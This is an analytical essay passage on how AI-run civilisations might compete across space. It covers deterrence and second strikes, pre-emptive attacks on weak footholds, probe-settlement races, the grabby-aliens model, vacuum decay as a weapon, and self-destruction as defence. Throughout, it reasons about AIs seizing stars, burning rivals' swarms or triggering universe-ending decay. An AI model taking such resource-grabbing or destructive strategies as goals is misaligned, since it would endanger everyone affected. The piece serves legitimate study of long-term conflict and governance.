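Gwern's *Colder Wars* lists four features of nuclear weapons that made a first strike tempting early in the Cold War: attacks could come from many places at once, each was devastating, nobody could block them, and the warning came too late to act on. Gwern argues that space makes all four worse. Attackers in space can come from any direction, and a beam gives no warning. But one hit can't destroy a swarm or a scattered set of habitats as it can a city, and a defender with stations far from home can stop some projectiles. His argument is strongest for a civilisation on one planet and weakens as the civilisation spreads out.

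On Earth, second-strike forces, which survive an attack and can retaliate, eventually made a first strike unattractive. *Colder Wars* suggests two versions for space. One is a fleet that waits silently in deep space, listening for a regular signal from home, and sets off to retaliate if the signal stops. It would play the role of missile submarines, but a broken transmitter could start a war.

The fleet's retaliation would also be slow. With the home swarm gone, nobody could launch the fleet or power its lasers, so it would need to carry its own fuel. If its rockets reached a tenth of light speed, crossing ten light-years would take a century.

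The other version is a constant stream of projectiles that will narrowly miss the rival unless a signal tells them to turn. At half the speed of light, each spends 20 years in flight, and a signal sent after an attack can catch only those launched in the previous ten years. The rival would also see a steady stream of near misses, which it could easily mistake for an attack.

An attacker that fires a beam across ten light-years has at least 20 years before anything can come back, while a nuclear-armed state could face a reply within the hour. The attacker can use that time to scatter its machines and turn its collectors edge-on. Retaliation could still do enough damage to deter an AI that cares about the distant future, but it would lack much of the shock of a nuclear reply.

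A foothold has no second-strike force of its own, so it depends on its parent's willingness to start a war over what may be only a million tonnes of machinery. The United States had similar difficulty convincing the Soviet Union that it would risk its own cities to defend an ally. The threat of retaliation is more believable if the parent's launchers react automatically, but they could also react to a false alarm.

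### Why a temporary weakness invites attack

In the early Cold War, some Americans wanted to attack the Soviet Union before it had the atomic bomb, and later before it had many bombs or the hydrogen bomb. They reasoned that a weak enemy who will become strong is easiest to attack now. Gwern thinks this looks foolish in hindsight, because the Soviets got all of these weapons and the world didn't end. Striking early is much more urgent against a rival whose industry doubles every year, because an attacker that waits ten years faces a thousand times as much industry.

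Light delay leaves an AI little time to decide whether to attack a new foothold. Suppose a foothold is weak for 56 years and its neighbour is ten light-years away. The neighbour sees the landing in year ten and has to fire by year 46 for its beam to arrive in time, which leaves 36 years to decide. If the foothold is weak for only 20 years, the neighbour has to fire on the day it sees the landing. It might therefore adopt a rule in advance, such as attacking every probe that lands within ten light-years, but it would then attack harmless settlers too. If such a foothold were more than ten light-years away, the AI could strike in time only by reacting to launches or by firing at systems that were still empty.

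An AI has the most reason to attack a young neighbour if mature swarms remain easy to burn, as they seem to be between neighbouring stars. It has less reason if mature systems can hold out against equals, because the neighbour then won't be able to conquer anyone when it matures. Bargains could also reduce the incentive to strike first, if the AIs had some way to make promises binding.

### Could anyone keep the peace?

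The philosopher Émile Torres argued in 2018 that spreading through space would expose humanity's descendants to a catastrophic war. John Danaher sets out the argument in *Thomas Hobbes in Space* (Philosophical Disquisitions, 2018). Hobbes, a 17th-century philosopher, thought people without a government fight to get scarce resources, to protect themselves, and to gain a reputation that frightens others. His remedy was the Leviathan, a state powerful enough to stop everyone else from using force. Torres argues that space needs a Leviathan too, but that nobody could build one, so nobody could rule out such a war.

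Danaher finds three reasons in Torres's paper to think a Leviathan is impossible: separated colonies would evolve into species that didn't understand one another, the distances would be too great for common institutions, and future weapons might be so destructive that deterrence would fail. Torres also considers whether democracy or trade could keep the peace without a central power, and answers that nothing guarantees the colonies would be democratic or have anything to trade. The political scientist Daniel Deudney makes a related case against expansion in *Dark Skies* (2020), though he mostly discusses settlements inside the solar system.

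Danaher objects that the argument shows at most that a terrible war is possible, without establishing how likely it is. He also thinks isolation could make war less likely, because people fight over shared resources and have little reason to care about neighbours 200 light-years away. He adds that those who take every remote threat seriously may be the most inclined to strike pre-emptively. The same concern applies to the dark forest theory, because it is most dangerous if people believe it.

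In *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*, a reply to Torres, Milan Ćirković argues that aggression, territoriality and favouritism towards kin came from natural selection, and that minds that no longer evolve that way should leave them behind. This may be too optimistic for AIs, because an AI can want a star's energy for almost any goal, without any inherited aggression. Ćirković later says that an AI devoted to making spaceships would beat one devoted to making paperclips and fill the universe with its own values. Such competition is also a form of selection, and it favours the AIs that expand fastest.

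His point about scale is stronger. Ćirković says that Torres treats the solar system, nearby stars and other galaxies as if they were alike. He considers delays of minutes or hours inside one system trivial, and compares delays of years or decades to those of ancient empires. He expects some of the consequences Torres describes only when delays reach thousands of years or more. But a Roman governor could expect an answer within months, not 20 years. The comparison with empires works better for rulers who live for millennia, or for an AI that can send a copy of itself to govern each system.

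Ćirković expects defenders of planetary systems to have an overwhelming advantage unless the technology is very unequal. Defenders could destroy everything worth stealing except the star, and even if 99% of the galaxy's stars had owners, billions would remain unclaimed. He also dismisses the idea of weapons that could destroy a galaxy. Pulling the Milky Way's stars apart would take tens of millions of years and about 6 × 10⁵⁰ joules, the energy released by completely converting the mass of more than 3,000 Suns.

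These replies are reasonable for established systems, but they leave out new settlements. A new settlement can have the same technology as its neighbour and still be a trillion times smaller. Unclaimed stars elsewhere don't help an AI whose neighbour attacks everything that lands nearby. Torres may well be right that no distant authority could prevent such attacks. Whether they lead to constant war depends on how long settlements stay weak, which neither of them estimates.

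### What Earth's survival tells us

Earth would be an easy target for a mature rival. Millidge and Wiblin both argue that a hostile galaxy-scale civilisation nearby could have seen life on Earth and destroyed it with a beam, so life's survival is evidence that no such civilisation exists. Millidge points out that forests and coral reefs have been visible for hundreds of millions of years to anyone with good enough telescopes. Wiblin thinks an attack in the next thousand years is very unlikely because none has come in the past billion.

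Suppose you start out thinking there is a 10% chance of a hostile neighbour, and that Earth would have had only a 1% chance of surviving one. After learning that Earth has survived, you should lower your estimate to

(0.1 × 0.01) / (0.1 × 0.01 + 0.9 × 1) ≈ 0.1%

The obvious objection is that if aliens had destroyed Earth, no one would be here to notice. Everyone who asks this question therefore finds a surviving planet, whether or not the galaxy is dangerous.

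Earth's survival is evidence even though we had to survive to notice it. The philosopher John Leslie's firing squad is a good analogy. A prisoner faces 50 marksmen, and all of them miss. The prisoner wouldn't be alive to notice if they had hit, but should still suspect that they missed on purpose.

The reply is less secure if there are many living planets. Hostile civilisations might leave one planet in a hundred alive, whereas in a peaceful universe all of them would survive. Either universe would contain observers who find their own planet intact. If you reason as a random member of whatever observers exist, your survival isn't evidence for either universe. If you also think you are more likely to exist in a universe with more observers, the odds shift towards the peaceful universe by a factor of 100, and the original calculation is right again. Philosophers haven't settled which way of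 reasoning is correct.

The time intelligence took to evolve on Earth is some evidence of how often hostile neighbours destroy planets with life. If they destroyed half of all such planets every 100 million years, only one in 32 would last 500 million years, and most surviving observers would live on planets where intelligence appeared quickly. Life on Earth had been visible from other star systems for a very long time before we evolved, which suggests that the rate of destruction is low, unless intelligence always takes this long.

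A bigger weakness is that the billion quiet years Wiblin cites are evidence only against neighbours that attack any planet with life. They are very weak evidence against neighbours that wait for a technological rival to appear, which is the kind the dark forest hypothesis describes. Humans have barely started to look like a rival. Our strong radio signals are about a century old, so only civilisations within roughly 50 light-years could have detected them and hit us with a beam by now. Observers in Andromeda would still see Earth as it was 2.5 million years ago, with no cities, farms or radio.

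## The settlement race and where borders would fall

An AI that wants more territory has no need to attack while empty systems remain. Boiling away a neighbour's undefended swarm takes about 2.8 × 10³⁰ joules, and the attacker must still land something and win control of the system. A 20-kilogram probe at half the speed of light carries 2.8 × 10¹⁷ joules and can settle an empty star. With the energy of one attack, an AI could launch ten trillion such probes, or 40 for every star in the Milky Way. Rivals therefore have a strong incentive to settle unclaimed systems in parallel until none are left. Who gets which stars depends on when each side started, how fast its probes fly and whether both sides started from the same place.

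### From one planet to billions of galaxies

Armstrong and Sandberg calculated how quickly a single system could launch such an expansion. In their design, a Dyson swarm made from Mercury delivers a third of the Sun's output as usable power, and fixed launchers convert half of that power into the probes' kinetic energy. Each probe coasts to another galaxy, brakes and lands. Its replicator then builds a new swarm and new launchers, which send probes to nearby stars.

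Dust is the main danger to probes in flight. "Eternity in Six Hours" assumes that a probe can survive an impact with the energy of a grenade blast. At 99% of light speed, a grain weighing little more than a billionth of a gram hits that hard. The plan therefore sends 40 probes to each galaxy at that speed, to be confident that one arrives, and two at the lower speeds. The table shows how long the launchers would need the swarm's whole energy output.

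| Rocket used for braking | Mass at launch | Speed | Galaxies within reach | Launch time, 30-gram replicators | Launch time, 500-ton replicators |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission | 35 tonnes | 50% of light speed | 116 million | 30 minutes | 938 years |
| Fusion | 15 tonnes | 80% | 762 million | 6 hours | 11,400 years |
| Antimatter | 5 kg | 99% | 4.1 billion | 2.3 hours | 4,390 years |
| None | 1 kg | 99% | 4.1 billion | 24 minutes | 754 years |

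Probes without a rocket rely on the expansion of the universe to slow them down, which works only for the most distant galaxies. This expansion also limits the race by carrying faraway galaxies out of reach. Probes travelling at half the speed of light can reach galaxies now up to about 4 billion light-years away, and at 99% of the speed of light they can reach galaxies up to about 13 billion light-years away.

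Armstrong and Sandberg consider their figures for dust and rocket efficiency the weakest parts of the design. The number of spare probes needed grows exponentially with the amount of dust. If there were ten times as much coarse dust between galaxies, an AI sending probes at 99% of light speed would need hundreds of trillions per galaxy instead of 40.

Settling the home galaxy takes less energy. Sending one 20-kilogram probe at half the speed of light to each of the Milky Way's 250 billion stars would use the same swarm's output for about 18 minutes, although some spares would be needed because of the dust inside the galaxy. The probes would take up to 175,000 years to arrive. Energy therefore hardly limits how many stars an AI can aim for, and it matters in a race mainly because using more of it makes probes faster.

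### When the rivals start from different stars

Suppose two AIs live a distance D apart and expand at the same average speed v, but one starts a time τ earlier. On the line between their homes, they meet at a distance x from the first AI's home, where

x/v = τ + (D − x)/v, so x = D/2 + vτ/2

If both sides expand at speed v, a head start of τ moves the border vτ/2 beyond the midpoint. For homes ten light-years apart and expansion at half the speed of light, a head start of four years moves the border by one light-year.

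One light-year sounds minor, but there are hardly any stars between two neighbours, and nearly all the unclaimed ones lie in other directions. If both sides start together, the border is a flat plane and each gets half of the space around them. A head start bends the border around the latecomer. Far from both homes, the latecomer's share of the space is

(1 − vτ/D)/2

The table applies this to two distances, with both sides expanding at half the speed of light.

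| Head start | Latecomer's share, homes ten light-years apart | Latecomer's share, Milky Way and Andromeda |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 47.5% | 50% |
| 10 years | 25% | 50% |
| 20 years | Only its home system | 50% |
| 1 million years | Only its home system | 40% |
| 5 million years | Only its home galaxy | Only its home galaxy |

If two AIs start at neighbouring stars, a 20-year head start can decide who settles almost every system. By the time the second AI launches its probes, the first AI's probes have already reached its star, so they reach every other system first too. A delay of even a thousand years makes no noticeable difference to the border between AIs in different galaxies.

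A difference in speed matters even more than a head start if there is enough empty space, because the faster side eventually surrounds the slower one. Suppose the two home systems are ten light-years apart, both sides start at the same time, and one expands at 90% of light speed and the other at 99%. The slower side ends up with a ball of space about 105 light-years wide, however much empty space there was at the start.

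### How far apart separate origins are likely to be

*If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (Hanson, Martin and colleagues, 2021) estimates how civilisations with separate origins would divide the universe. It starts from the observation that humans seem to have appeared early. If advanced life has to pass n hard steps, each usually taking much longer than the time available, the chance of passing all of them by time T grows as Tⁿ. With the paper's middle estimate of six steps, doubling the time multiplies the chance by 64, so most advanced life should appear long after us.

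They explain our early arrival by a deadline. If expanding civilisations will soon fill the universe, anyone who finds an empty sky must appear before that happens. In the model, these "grabby" civilisations all expand at the same speed, visibly change the space they control, and last until another one displaces them. Olson (2014), in *Homogeneous cosmology with aggressively expanding civilizations*, had already compared this kind of expansion to bubbles forming and growing during a phase transition, such as steam bubbles in boiling water.

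Hanson and his co-authors estimate how often grabby civilisations appear by assuming that our current date is typical of the dates when such civilisations begin. They infer that these civilisations expand quickly from the fact that we see none. If expansion were slow, we would see large altered regions in the sky, whereas a civilisation expanding at close to light speed arrives soon after the light that reveals it. On these assumptions, grabby civilisations already control 40% to 50% of the universe. Each will eventually hold between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies, and we could meet one between 200 million and 2 billion years from now.

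When two fronts meet in the model, both stop. This is an assumption, so the model provides no evidence that borders would be peaceful. We can't test the assumption against the data either, because the date humanity appeared and the empty sky would look the same if civilisations went to war after meeting.

The estimate of speed is also open to doubt. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) argues that machines might expand without visibly changing much, in which case an empty-looking sky is weaker evidence that nobody is expanding. Armstrong and Sandberg likewise thought that taking the universe discreetly would be only slightly harder than taking it openly. Hanson and colleagues allow that the changes could be subtle. Expansion could then be slower, and astronomers might find long circular arcs in the sky where territories end.

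If the model is even roughly right, two neighbouring stars are very unlikely to have produced separate expanding civilisations, so AIs ten light-years apart probably come from the same home system. At the galaxy density Armstrong and Sandberg use, a region containing 100,000 galaxies is about 800 million light-years across. Borders between civilisations of separate origin would therefore run mostly through the space between galaxies, where Millidge thinks defense has a large advantage.

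### When both sides start from the same place

If both sides launch from the same system at the same speed, the later one gets only what the first leaves empty. It can do better only with faster probes. Suppose the first side's probes travel at v₁ and the second side's leave τ later at a higher speed v₂. They draw level at a distance x, where

x/v₁ = τ + x/v₂, so x = v₁v₂τ/(v₂ − v₁)

A probe that leaves a year late at 99% of light speed overtakes one travelling at 90% after 9.9 light-years. The early side then keeps only the handful of stars within that distance. If the early probe travels at 99% and the late one at 99.9%, the late one overtakes after 110 light-years.

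Sandberg (2018), in *Space races*, uses the same relation to work out when to wait for better technology. For a target a billion light-years away, a year's delay is worthwhile if it makes the probe faster by just a billionth of light speed. He suggests that rational competitors might all wait until their technology stops improving. The side with more resources would then win everything, because it could send a slightly faster probe to every target the other side chose.

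Going faster takes much more energy if the probe brakes with a rocket. With the fusion rocket that Armstrong and Sandberg assume, a probe that can stop from 63% of light speed instead of 50% needs so much more fuel that it is ten times heavier at launch, and launching it takes 19 times as much energy.

A small advantage in resources gives a very small lead. Suppose one AI has 51% of the home system's power and the other has 49%. Both send 30-gram replicators to the same stars at about half the speed of light. The richer AI can spend 4% more energy on each probe, but much of that goes into carrying extra fuel, and the probe flies only about 0.4% faster. It reaches a star ten light-years away 28 days before its rival.

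Sandberg assumes that once an owner has claimed resources, nobody can take them. A 28-day lead doesn't seem long enough to justify this. If industry doubles every year, the first replicator has grown by about 5% when the second one lands. A 30-gram replicator needs about 71 years to grow to 10²⁰ kilograms, and the richer AI's lead reaches that length only when its probes are some 9,000 light-years from home. At shorter distances, both sides would land in the same systems while each was still weak, and their settlements would be intermingled. The AIs would then have to divide the systems by agreement or fight over them one at a time.

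The poorer side could also aim at fewer stars and send faster probes to them, although Sandberg notes that a richer rival who finds out can do the same. This gives both sides a reason to hide their plans. Physical limits on speed also help the poorer side. By his estimate, the thin gas between the stars would heat a one-metre cube travelling at about 99.7% of light speed to the melting point of iron. Once both sides have reached such a limit, using more energy can't make a probe arrive earlier, and launching extra probes improves the odds of success without guaranteeing it.

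The poorer group could also settle nearby stars first and use their energy for a faster launch. In Sandberg's example, the richer group has 80% of the home system's resources, and its probes travel at 83% of light speed, reaching a destination 200 light-years away in 240 years. The poorer group's probes can travel at only 55% of light speed and would take 361 years. But if the poorer group spends seven to 40 years gathering resources before the long trip, it can arrive first, in as little as 214 years.

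The example is too optimistic for such a short race. Sandberg's formula spreads resources evenly through space, but a probe travelling at 55% of light speed would not reach even Proxima Centauri within seven years. He also warns that the time needed to develop new systems could defeat the plan. He estimates it at around 40 years, which is all the time available. The strategy should work better over thousands or millions of light-years, where a few decades hardly matter. The richer side could use it too, and failing to do so would be a serious mistake.

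### Would the racers burn up what they are racing for?

A race to settle stars could leave few resources for anything else. *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (Hanson, 1998) models colonists who spread outward for many generations, with varied goals and no central authority. Whoever lands first at a star keeps it. Any colony that pauses to enjoy its resources falls behind, so the front comes to consist of colonists that turn nearly everything into faster and tougher probes. On average, only one of the probes launched from a star at the very front survives to found a new colony.

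Hanson's results imply that the trade-offs at the front could be extreme, with a trillion ordinary probes worth no more than a million that can penetrate twice as far, or a thousand that can penetrate four times as far. He still expects the colonists to leave behind large quiet regions with plenty of unused resources, because hardly anyone would stay to exploit them.

Armstrong and Sandberg reply that this kind of selection needs many generations, while their probes need only two or three to reach nearly every star, so a copied AI has little opportunity to evolve into one that cares only about speed. Sandberg also thinks the resources needed for speed are small compared with what the winner of the race could gain. Raising each probe's kinetic energy a hundred million times, which is far more than any practical speed requires, would mean gathering resources from a region only 464 times as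 wide. That region would be large compared with the distances between neighbouring stars, but a tiny part of the reachable universe. Sandberg still expects waste if rivals launch enormous numbers of probes that each have only a small chance of winning.

An AI also doesn't have to give up its other goals to stay in the race. Suppose it wants to build something worthwhile around every star, while its rival wants only to expand. It can focus only on expanding at first too, and start building once the frontier has moved on. Its probes have to carry extra instructions, but a probe already needs so much data that these might add only a billionth to its storage. If that slowed the probe by a trillionth, it would fall a hundredth of a light-year behind over ten billion light-years, much less than the delays from dust or from uneven distances between stars.

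In an endless universe, even this difference would eventually let the faster rival surround the slower one. If they started ten light-years apart, surrounding it would take about ten trillion light-years of expansion. Probes at 99% of light speed can reach only about 13 billion light-years, so the race ends long before the difference matters. Spending resources on speed also becomes less useful as empty systems run out, and colonists at the last ones gain nothing from it.

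The argument seems sound about speed, but it depends on the AI being able to keep its systems after it stops racing. If holding a star means spending most of its output on weapons, an AI with other goals is at a disadvantage however fast its probes were.

Hanson (2008) wrote that the outcome depends on how strongly our descendants coordinate during a crucial period. If one AI controlled the home system before the first launch, or if several had an agreement they could enforce, no AI would need to use up resources for speed. Enforcing the agreement would be much harder after the probes had left.

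### The race inside the home system

The forum post *3 stages of competition for the long term future* divides the contest into a race to control Earth, a race for the Sun's energy and a race for the galaxy. Its subjective guess is that the first stage decides about 70% of the long-term outcome, the second about 30% and the third almost nothing. This ranking makes sense if rivals from the same system start the later races with resources they won in the earlier ones.

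The case for the second stage is that space has much more room for growth. Humanity uses roughly 20 trillion watts. About 13 doublings would match all the sunlight that reaches Earth, though waste heat would probably stop growth sooner. Matching the Sun's whole output would take about 44 doublings. An AI that started industry in space could therefore overtake a much larger economy that stayed on Earth. Even a thousandth of a complete swarm would produce about 19 billion times as much energy as humanity uses now. The post's figure, 700 million times as much energy as Earth, is too low by that measure.

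Because most of a swarm appears in the last few doublings, rivals might not realise how far behind they were until late in the race. The post suggests that a builder could pose as an asteroid-mining company, but gives this only about a 20% chance of working, and even then not for long.

Commenters on the post disagreed about whether the second stage would matter. One thought Earth has so much room for growth that somebody could gain a decisive advantage without leaving it. Another argued that no faction with the necessary technology would let a rival start a year earlier. A third compared going from today's space industry to a self-replicating one with going from a medieval blacksmith to a gigafactory, and thought that doing it quickly would take an effort too large to hide. These objections make a secret victory less likely, but they are weaker evidence that the Sun's energy wouldn't be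 decisive, since the leader on Earth would presumably use its lead to get to space first.

Dividing one star's energy is harder than dividing a group of stars. An AI can build its collectors inside a rival's orbit and shade them, as the post points out. At a tenth of Earth's distance from the Sun, a full swarm needs a hundredth as much material, although thin collectors there would reach about 770°C. Each side has a reason to build closer in than the other until the collectors can't withstand the heat. Two AIs could share the sunlight by treaty, but the geometry wouldn't stop either from building inside the other's orbit.

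An AI that was losing at home might try to leave early. The post favours staying, and rough figures support this. Suppose both AIs start with one tonne of industry that doubles every year. One sends its seed to Proxima Centauri at a tenth of light speed, arrives after 42 years and needs another 56 to reach 10²⁰ kilograms. The other stays and reaches that size in year 56. It can then launch probes at half the speed of light towards every nearby star, 42 years before its rival can do the same. Its probes reach Proxima in year 64, when the rival has about four million tonnes of industry there. Beams sent at the same time as the probes could arrive four years earlier. The AI that left might keep one system, if the AI that stayed allowed it to.

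In the cases Hanson could solve in his model, colonists likewise do best if they wait for growth at home to slow before launching.

### Could the first division last?

The philosopher William MacAskill argues in Forethought's essay on path-dependence that the first division of the stars could be permanent. In the past, defensive advantages such as castles and trenches lasted only until somebody invented a way to overcome them. At technological maturity, nothing important is left to invent, so a defensive advantage could last. If star systems are strongly defense-dominant at that point, whoever holds them can keep them indefinitely, even if no single power rules over everyone else.

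MacAskill expects that the final distribution of star systems would then depend heavily on the rule for first allocating them, even though owners might later sell systems or give them away. Under "finders keepers", the groups that are most powerful when settlement begins would control nearly everything from then on. An auction would give that control to whoever was richest at the time. MacAskill also thinks the decision could come surprisingly soon after AI starts to improve very rapidly, because launching the probes takes little energy.

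A reader of Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, a short summary of the essay, thought that natural selection would continue if several immortal powers with conflicting values kept fighting, leaving the future no more settled than the course of evolution. A strong advantage for defense would answer this objection, because no power could grow by conquering another, but a slight advantage might not be enough.

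How strong it has to be depends on how equal the shares are. At a cost ratio of k, a fully committed defender can hold off up to k times its own resources. If two AIs divide a region, the smaller side can therefore hold out only if its share is at least

1/(k + 1)

At a ratio of 100, a side with 1% of the stars can keep them. At a ratio of 5, the forum post's estimate for systems with primitive swarms, a side would need at least 17% of the stars to keep them. At a ratio of 1.2, it would need at least 45%, so the first division would last only if it were nearly equal.

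If star systems are easy to take, reaching them first is worth much less. In Sandberg's race, Hanson's frontier and the grabby aliens model, the first arrival keeps what it settles, so all three would predict the wrong final borders. Settling quickly would still help, because more systems mean more industry for the war that follows. But an AI would have to divide its resources between probes and weapons from the start, and it could lose an early lead in territory to a rival that had armed itself.

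Sandberg defends his assumption with the scorched-earth strategy that Shulman also describes. He supposes that a mature civilisation can convert matter directly into energy, which would make the threat believable, because an owner with only a star and fusion couldn't use up its fuel quickly enough.

MacAskill's argument is therefore more secure for civilisations that start in different galaxies than for AIs that start in the same system. Neighbours ten light-years apart could burn each other's swarms within days, even if neither could easily land and take over. The first division of the stars might survive such a war, leaving each AI with systems where it could no longer safely keep a swarm.

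## Destruction, threats and subversion without conquest

Stations, dust and lasers protect a star system against approaching objects. They can't stop a radio message or a change in the laws of physics that spreads at nearly light speed. An AI could use either to harm a rival without landing any machines.

### How a vacuum could decay

Our vacuum, the state that empty space is in, may be only metastable, meaning that a state with lower energy exists. It would then be like a ball resting in a hollow partway down a mountain, which stays there unless something pushes it over the rim.

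The evidence for this comes from the Higgs field, which fills all of space and gives many particles their mass. In slides on vacuum decay, the physicist Kaplanek describes the field's energy with a formula equivalent to

U(H) = −m²|H|² + λ|H|⁴

where H is the strength of the field, m sets the scale of its mass, and λ measures how strongly the field acts on itself. While λ is positive, the energy rises steeply at large values of H, so the field settles in a minimum. But λ changes with energy, and the particle masses that physicists have measured suggest that it turns negative at very high energies. The curve then bends down towards a deeper minimum. In that case our vacuum would be extremely long-lived but not absolutely stable, provided no undiscovered particles change the calculation.

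The expected lifetime of the vacuum is very uncertain. *At Quanta This Week, With a Piece on Vacuum Decay* (2024), a physicist's blog post, traces the uncertainty to measurements of the Higgs and top quark masses and the strength of the strong force. These quantities affect an exponent, so a small error in one of them can change the lifetime by many powers of ten.

Decay would start in a tiny bubble of the lower-energy vacuum. The bubble's wall takes energy to create, in proportion to its area, while the space inside releases energy in proportion to its volume. For a bubble of radius R, the total is

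E = 4πR²σ − (4/3)πR³ε

where σ is the wall's energy per unit of area and ε is the energy released per unit of volume. A bubble with a radius below 2σ/ε shrinks and disappears. A larger one releases more energy by growing than its wall costs, so it keeps growing. The released energy pushes the wall outward, and after a time t the radius is

R(t) = √(R₀² + c²t²)

where R₀ is the radius at the start. By the time the bubble is ten times its original size, the wall is moving at 99.5% of light speed. Light from the bubble's creation stays ahead of the wall by no more than R₀, so a target's warning can't exceed the time light takes to cross that distance. For a bubble that started out the size of an atom, this is less than a billionth of a billionth of a second.

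*The Probability of Vacuum Metastability and Artificial Vacuum Decay* (Stone, Saleh and colleagues, 2025) says a vacuum decay bubble would destroy the accessible universe as we know it by deeply altering the effective laws of physics. A shield wouldn't help, because the bubble's wall would destroy the shield too.

### Could anyone trigger it?

Ordinary particle collisions probably can't start a bubble. Cosmic rays have been colliding for billions of years with far more energy than any human accelerator can produce, and the vacuum has survived, although we wouldn't be here to notice if it hadn't. A random collision is also very unlikely to arrange its energy in the shape a bubble needs.

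A mature AI could try to trigger vacuum decay with arrangements that don't occur in nature. Stone (2025), in *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future*, suggests that it might concentrate enough energy in a small volume or manipulate the fundamental fields directly. Moss (2024), in *Seeded Vacuum Decay*, considers whether decay might start around a black hole, as bubbles and crystals often form around an impurity. The black holes astronomers have found evidently don't cause decay quickly, so a useful seed would probably have to be much smaller.

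In the replies to Carlsmith's talk, the commenter who thought space was 80% likely to favour defense also gave about a 40% chance that anyone in our universe could cause vacuum decay. This is weak evidence, because the commenter was relaying an impression from the best-informed people they had heard from, without naming them or giving their reasons.

Other guesses are not much better. Stone gives a 50% chance that the laws of physics permit vacuum decay. On the forecasting site Metaculus, 30 forecasters also arrived at 50% for the question *Do we live in a false vacuum?* The vacuum could be metastable without anyone being able to trigger its decay, so the chance that someone could trigger it should be lower. If the chance of metastability is 50%, the commenter's 40% implies an 80% chance that somebody could trigger decay if the vacuum is metastable. That seems high, since nobody knows how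 to build a device that would do it.

The question is still open, so Stone, Saleh and colleagues surveyed experts about it. They believe this is the first structured survey of its kind, according to their summary, *Vacuum Decay*. Calculating how much energy a trigger needs would be more useful than any survey, but the calculation depends on physics at energies nobody has tested.

### How far the damage would reach

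If one of two AIs ten light-years apart started a vacuum decay bubble, the bubble would reach the other AI in ten years and Andromeda in 2.5 million years. Sandberg's point that vacuum decay is a local problem therefore applies only at much larger distances, where the expansion of the universe carries galaxies away faster than the bubble can follow.

A bubble that started here today could reach several billion galaxies, those now up to about 16 billion light-years away, but they occupy only about 4% of the volume of the observable universe. Bubbles that start later reach less. In about 11 billion years, when the distances between distant galaxies have doubled, a bubble that started here could reach only galaxies that are now within about 9 billion light-years. In his interview with 80,000 Hours, Sandberg imagines some colonists travelling to "really far corners" so that intelligence would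 be sure to survive somewhere. This could save a civilisation's descendants, but it would not protect the systems left behind.

Someone replying to Carlsmith's talk objected that space can't favor defense if somebody can destroy everything. The commenter answered that vacuum decay gets nobody any resources, so it should be treated separately from conquest. An AI could gain from it only in odd cases. In another reply, someone imagined an AI that wants to use its resources quickly. If it started a vacuum decay bubble inside its own region, rivals with slower plans would have less reason to fight over what was left. But in a region with a radius of ten light-years, the AI would have only ten years to benefit.

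The commenter also worried that an AI might be able to make stars explode or turn them into black holes. Fusing all the Sun's hydrogen would release over 2,000 times the energy needed to pull the Sun apart. But the first step of that fusion takes an average proton billions of years, and no known method would make all the hydrogen fuse at once.

Even an exploding star would do limited damage to machines in neighbouring systems. A typical supernova throws out material with about 10⁴⁴ joules of kinetic energy. Ten light-years away, the energy reaching each square metre would equal about a week of sunlight at Earth, and material moving at a thirtieth of light speed would take 300 years to arrive. The radiation could still be very dangerous for living things.

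Destroying a star by dropping a small black hole into it would take even longer. Light from the infalling gas pushes other gas away, which typically limits a black hole to doubling its mass every 30 million years or so. At that rate, a black hole with the mass of the Moon would need about 750 million years to swallow the Sun. The mass would still be there afterwards, and a mature AI might be able to extract energy from it.

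### Does one catastrophe become inevitable?

Stone argues that spreading out protects a civilisation against local disasters but increases the number of people or AIs who could cause a disaster that spreads everywhere. Besides vacuum decay, the possible disasters include hostile self-replicating probes and strange matter, a hypothetical form of matter that might convert ordinary matter on contact. Stone thinks the most likely motive for causing such a disaster is a wish to end suffering across a galaxy, but argues that motives hardly matter if enough independent systems have enough time.

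Suppose each of N systems has a chance p of causing such a disaster in any given century. The chance that none of them has done it after T centuries is

(1 − p)^(NT) ≈ e^(−pNT)

If a lone system had a one-in-a-trillion chance of disaster per century, it would take about 69 trillion years for the cumulative chance to reach 50%. The table shows how long it would take if all 250 billion stars in the Milky Way had owners with the same independent chance.

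| Chance per system per century | Time until a disaster is as likely as not |
|---|---|
| One in 10¹² | 280 years |
| One in 10¹⁵ | 280,000 years |
| One in 10¹⁸ | 280 million years |
| One in 10²⁰ | 28 billion years |

The arithmetic is sound, but it assumes that the systems behave independently. Suppose 1,000 systems each have a 1% chance of ever causing the disaster. If they choose independently, the chance that none does is 0.004%. But if all 1,000 run the same AI, and there is a 1% chance that it is the kind that would cause the disaster, the chance that none does is 99%. If the systems are divided into 100 groups of identical copies, and each group independently has that 1% chance, it is 37%. So the number of different decision-makers matters more than the number of stars, although identical AIs could still have separate accidents.

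The star systems also share the same physics. If vacuum decay is impossible, no number of attempts will cause it, so by Stone's estimate the chance that anyone destroys the galaxy this way can't exceed 50%. Stone's argument does assume that at least one disaster on the list is possible.

The chance of disaster per century might also fall over time, if the AIs agreed on safeguards or if dangerous ones disappeared early. If the chance for the whole galaxy is 1% in the first century and halves every century after that, the total chance never exceeds 2%.

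Stone also concludes more broadly that conflicts between star systems will eventually be offense-dominant, arguing that destructive power has always outpaced protection. Countries took thousands of years to build, for example, but nuclear weapons could destroy any of them within an hour. This comparison is about destroying territory, so it doesn't show that capturing it would be easy. Hostile probes would also have to get past the same defenses as any other invader. Vacuum decay is the strongest case for Stone's view because there is no known defense against it.

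Prevention would therefore have to happen before anyone built a trigger. Stone wants a system of government that travels with or ahead of the settlers, detects every activity that could lead to a disaster, and can stop it. Stone admits that several of these requirements amount to a description of God, and would ban interstellar travel until someone solves the problem.

Light delay makes remote supervision useless here. A supervisor ten light-years away couldn't stop a trigger until at least 20 years after someone began building it. Stone therefore expects a galaxy to need many superintelligences, acting separately but in coordination. Each system would need its own supervisor, and all of them would have to remain loyal.

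### Ruining your own system

A defender with a much less powerful weapon can still discourage conquest if it can ruin its own system before losing it. Suppose the system is worth V to the attacker, its owner has spent D on defenses, and the cost ratio is k. If the owner can destroy a share s of the value, conquest pays only when

(1 − s)V > kD

With a cost ratio of 1.2, an owner that can't destroy any of the system's value needs defenses worth 83% of that value to make conquest unprofitable. If the owner can destroy 90% of the value, it needs only 8.3%, the same as if the cost ratio were ten times higher.

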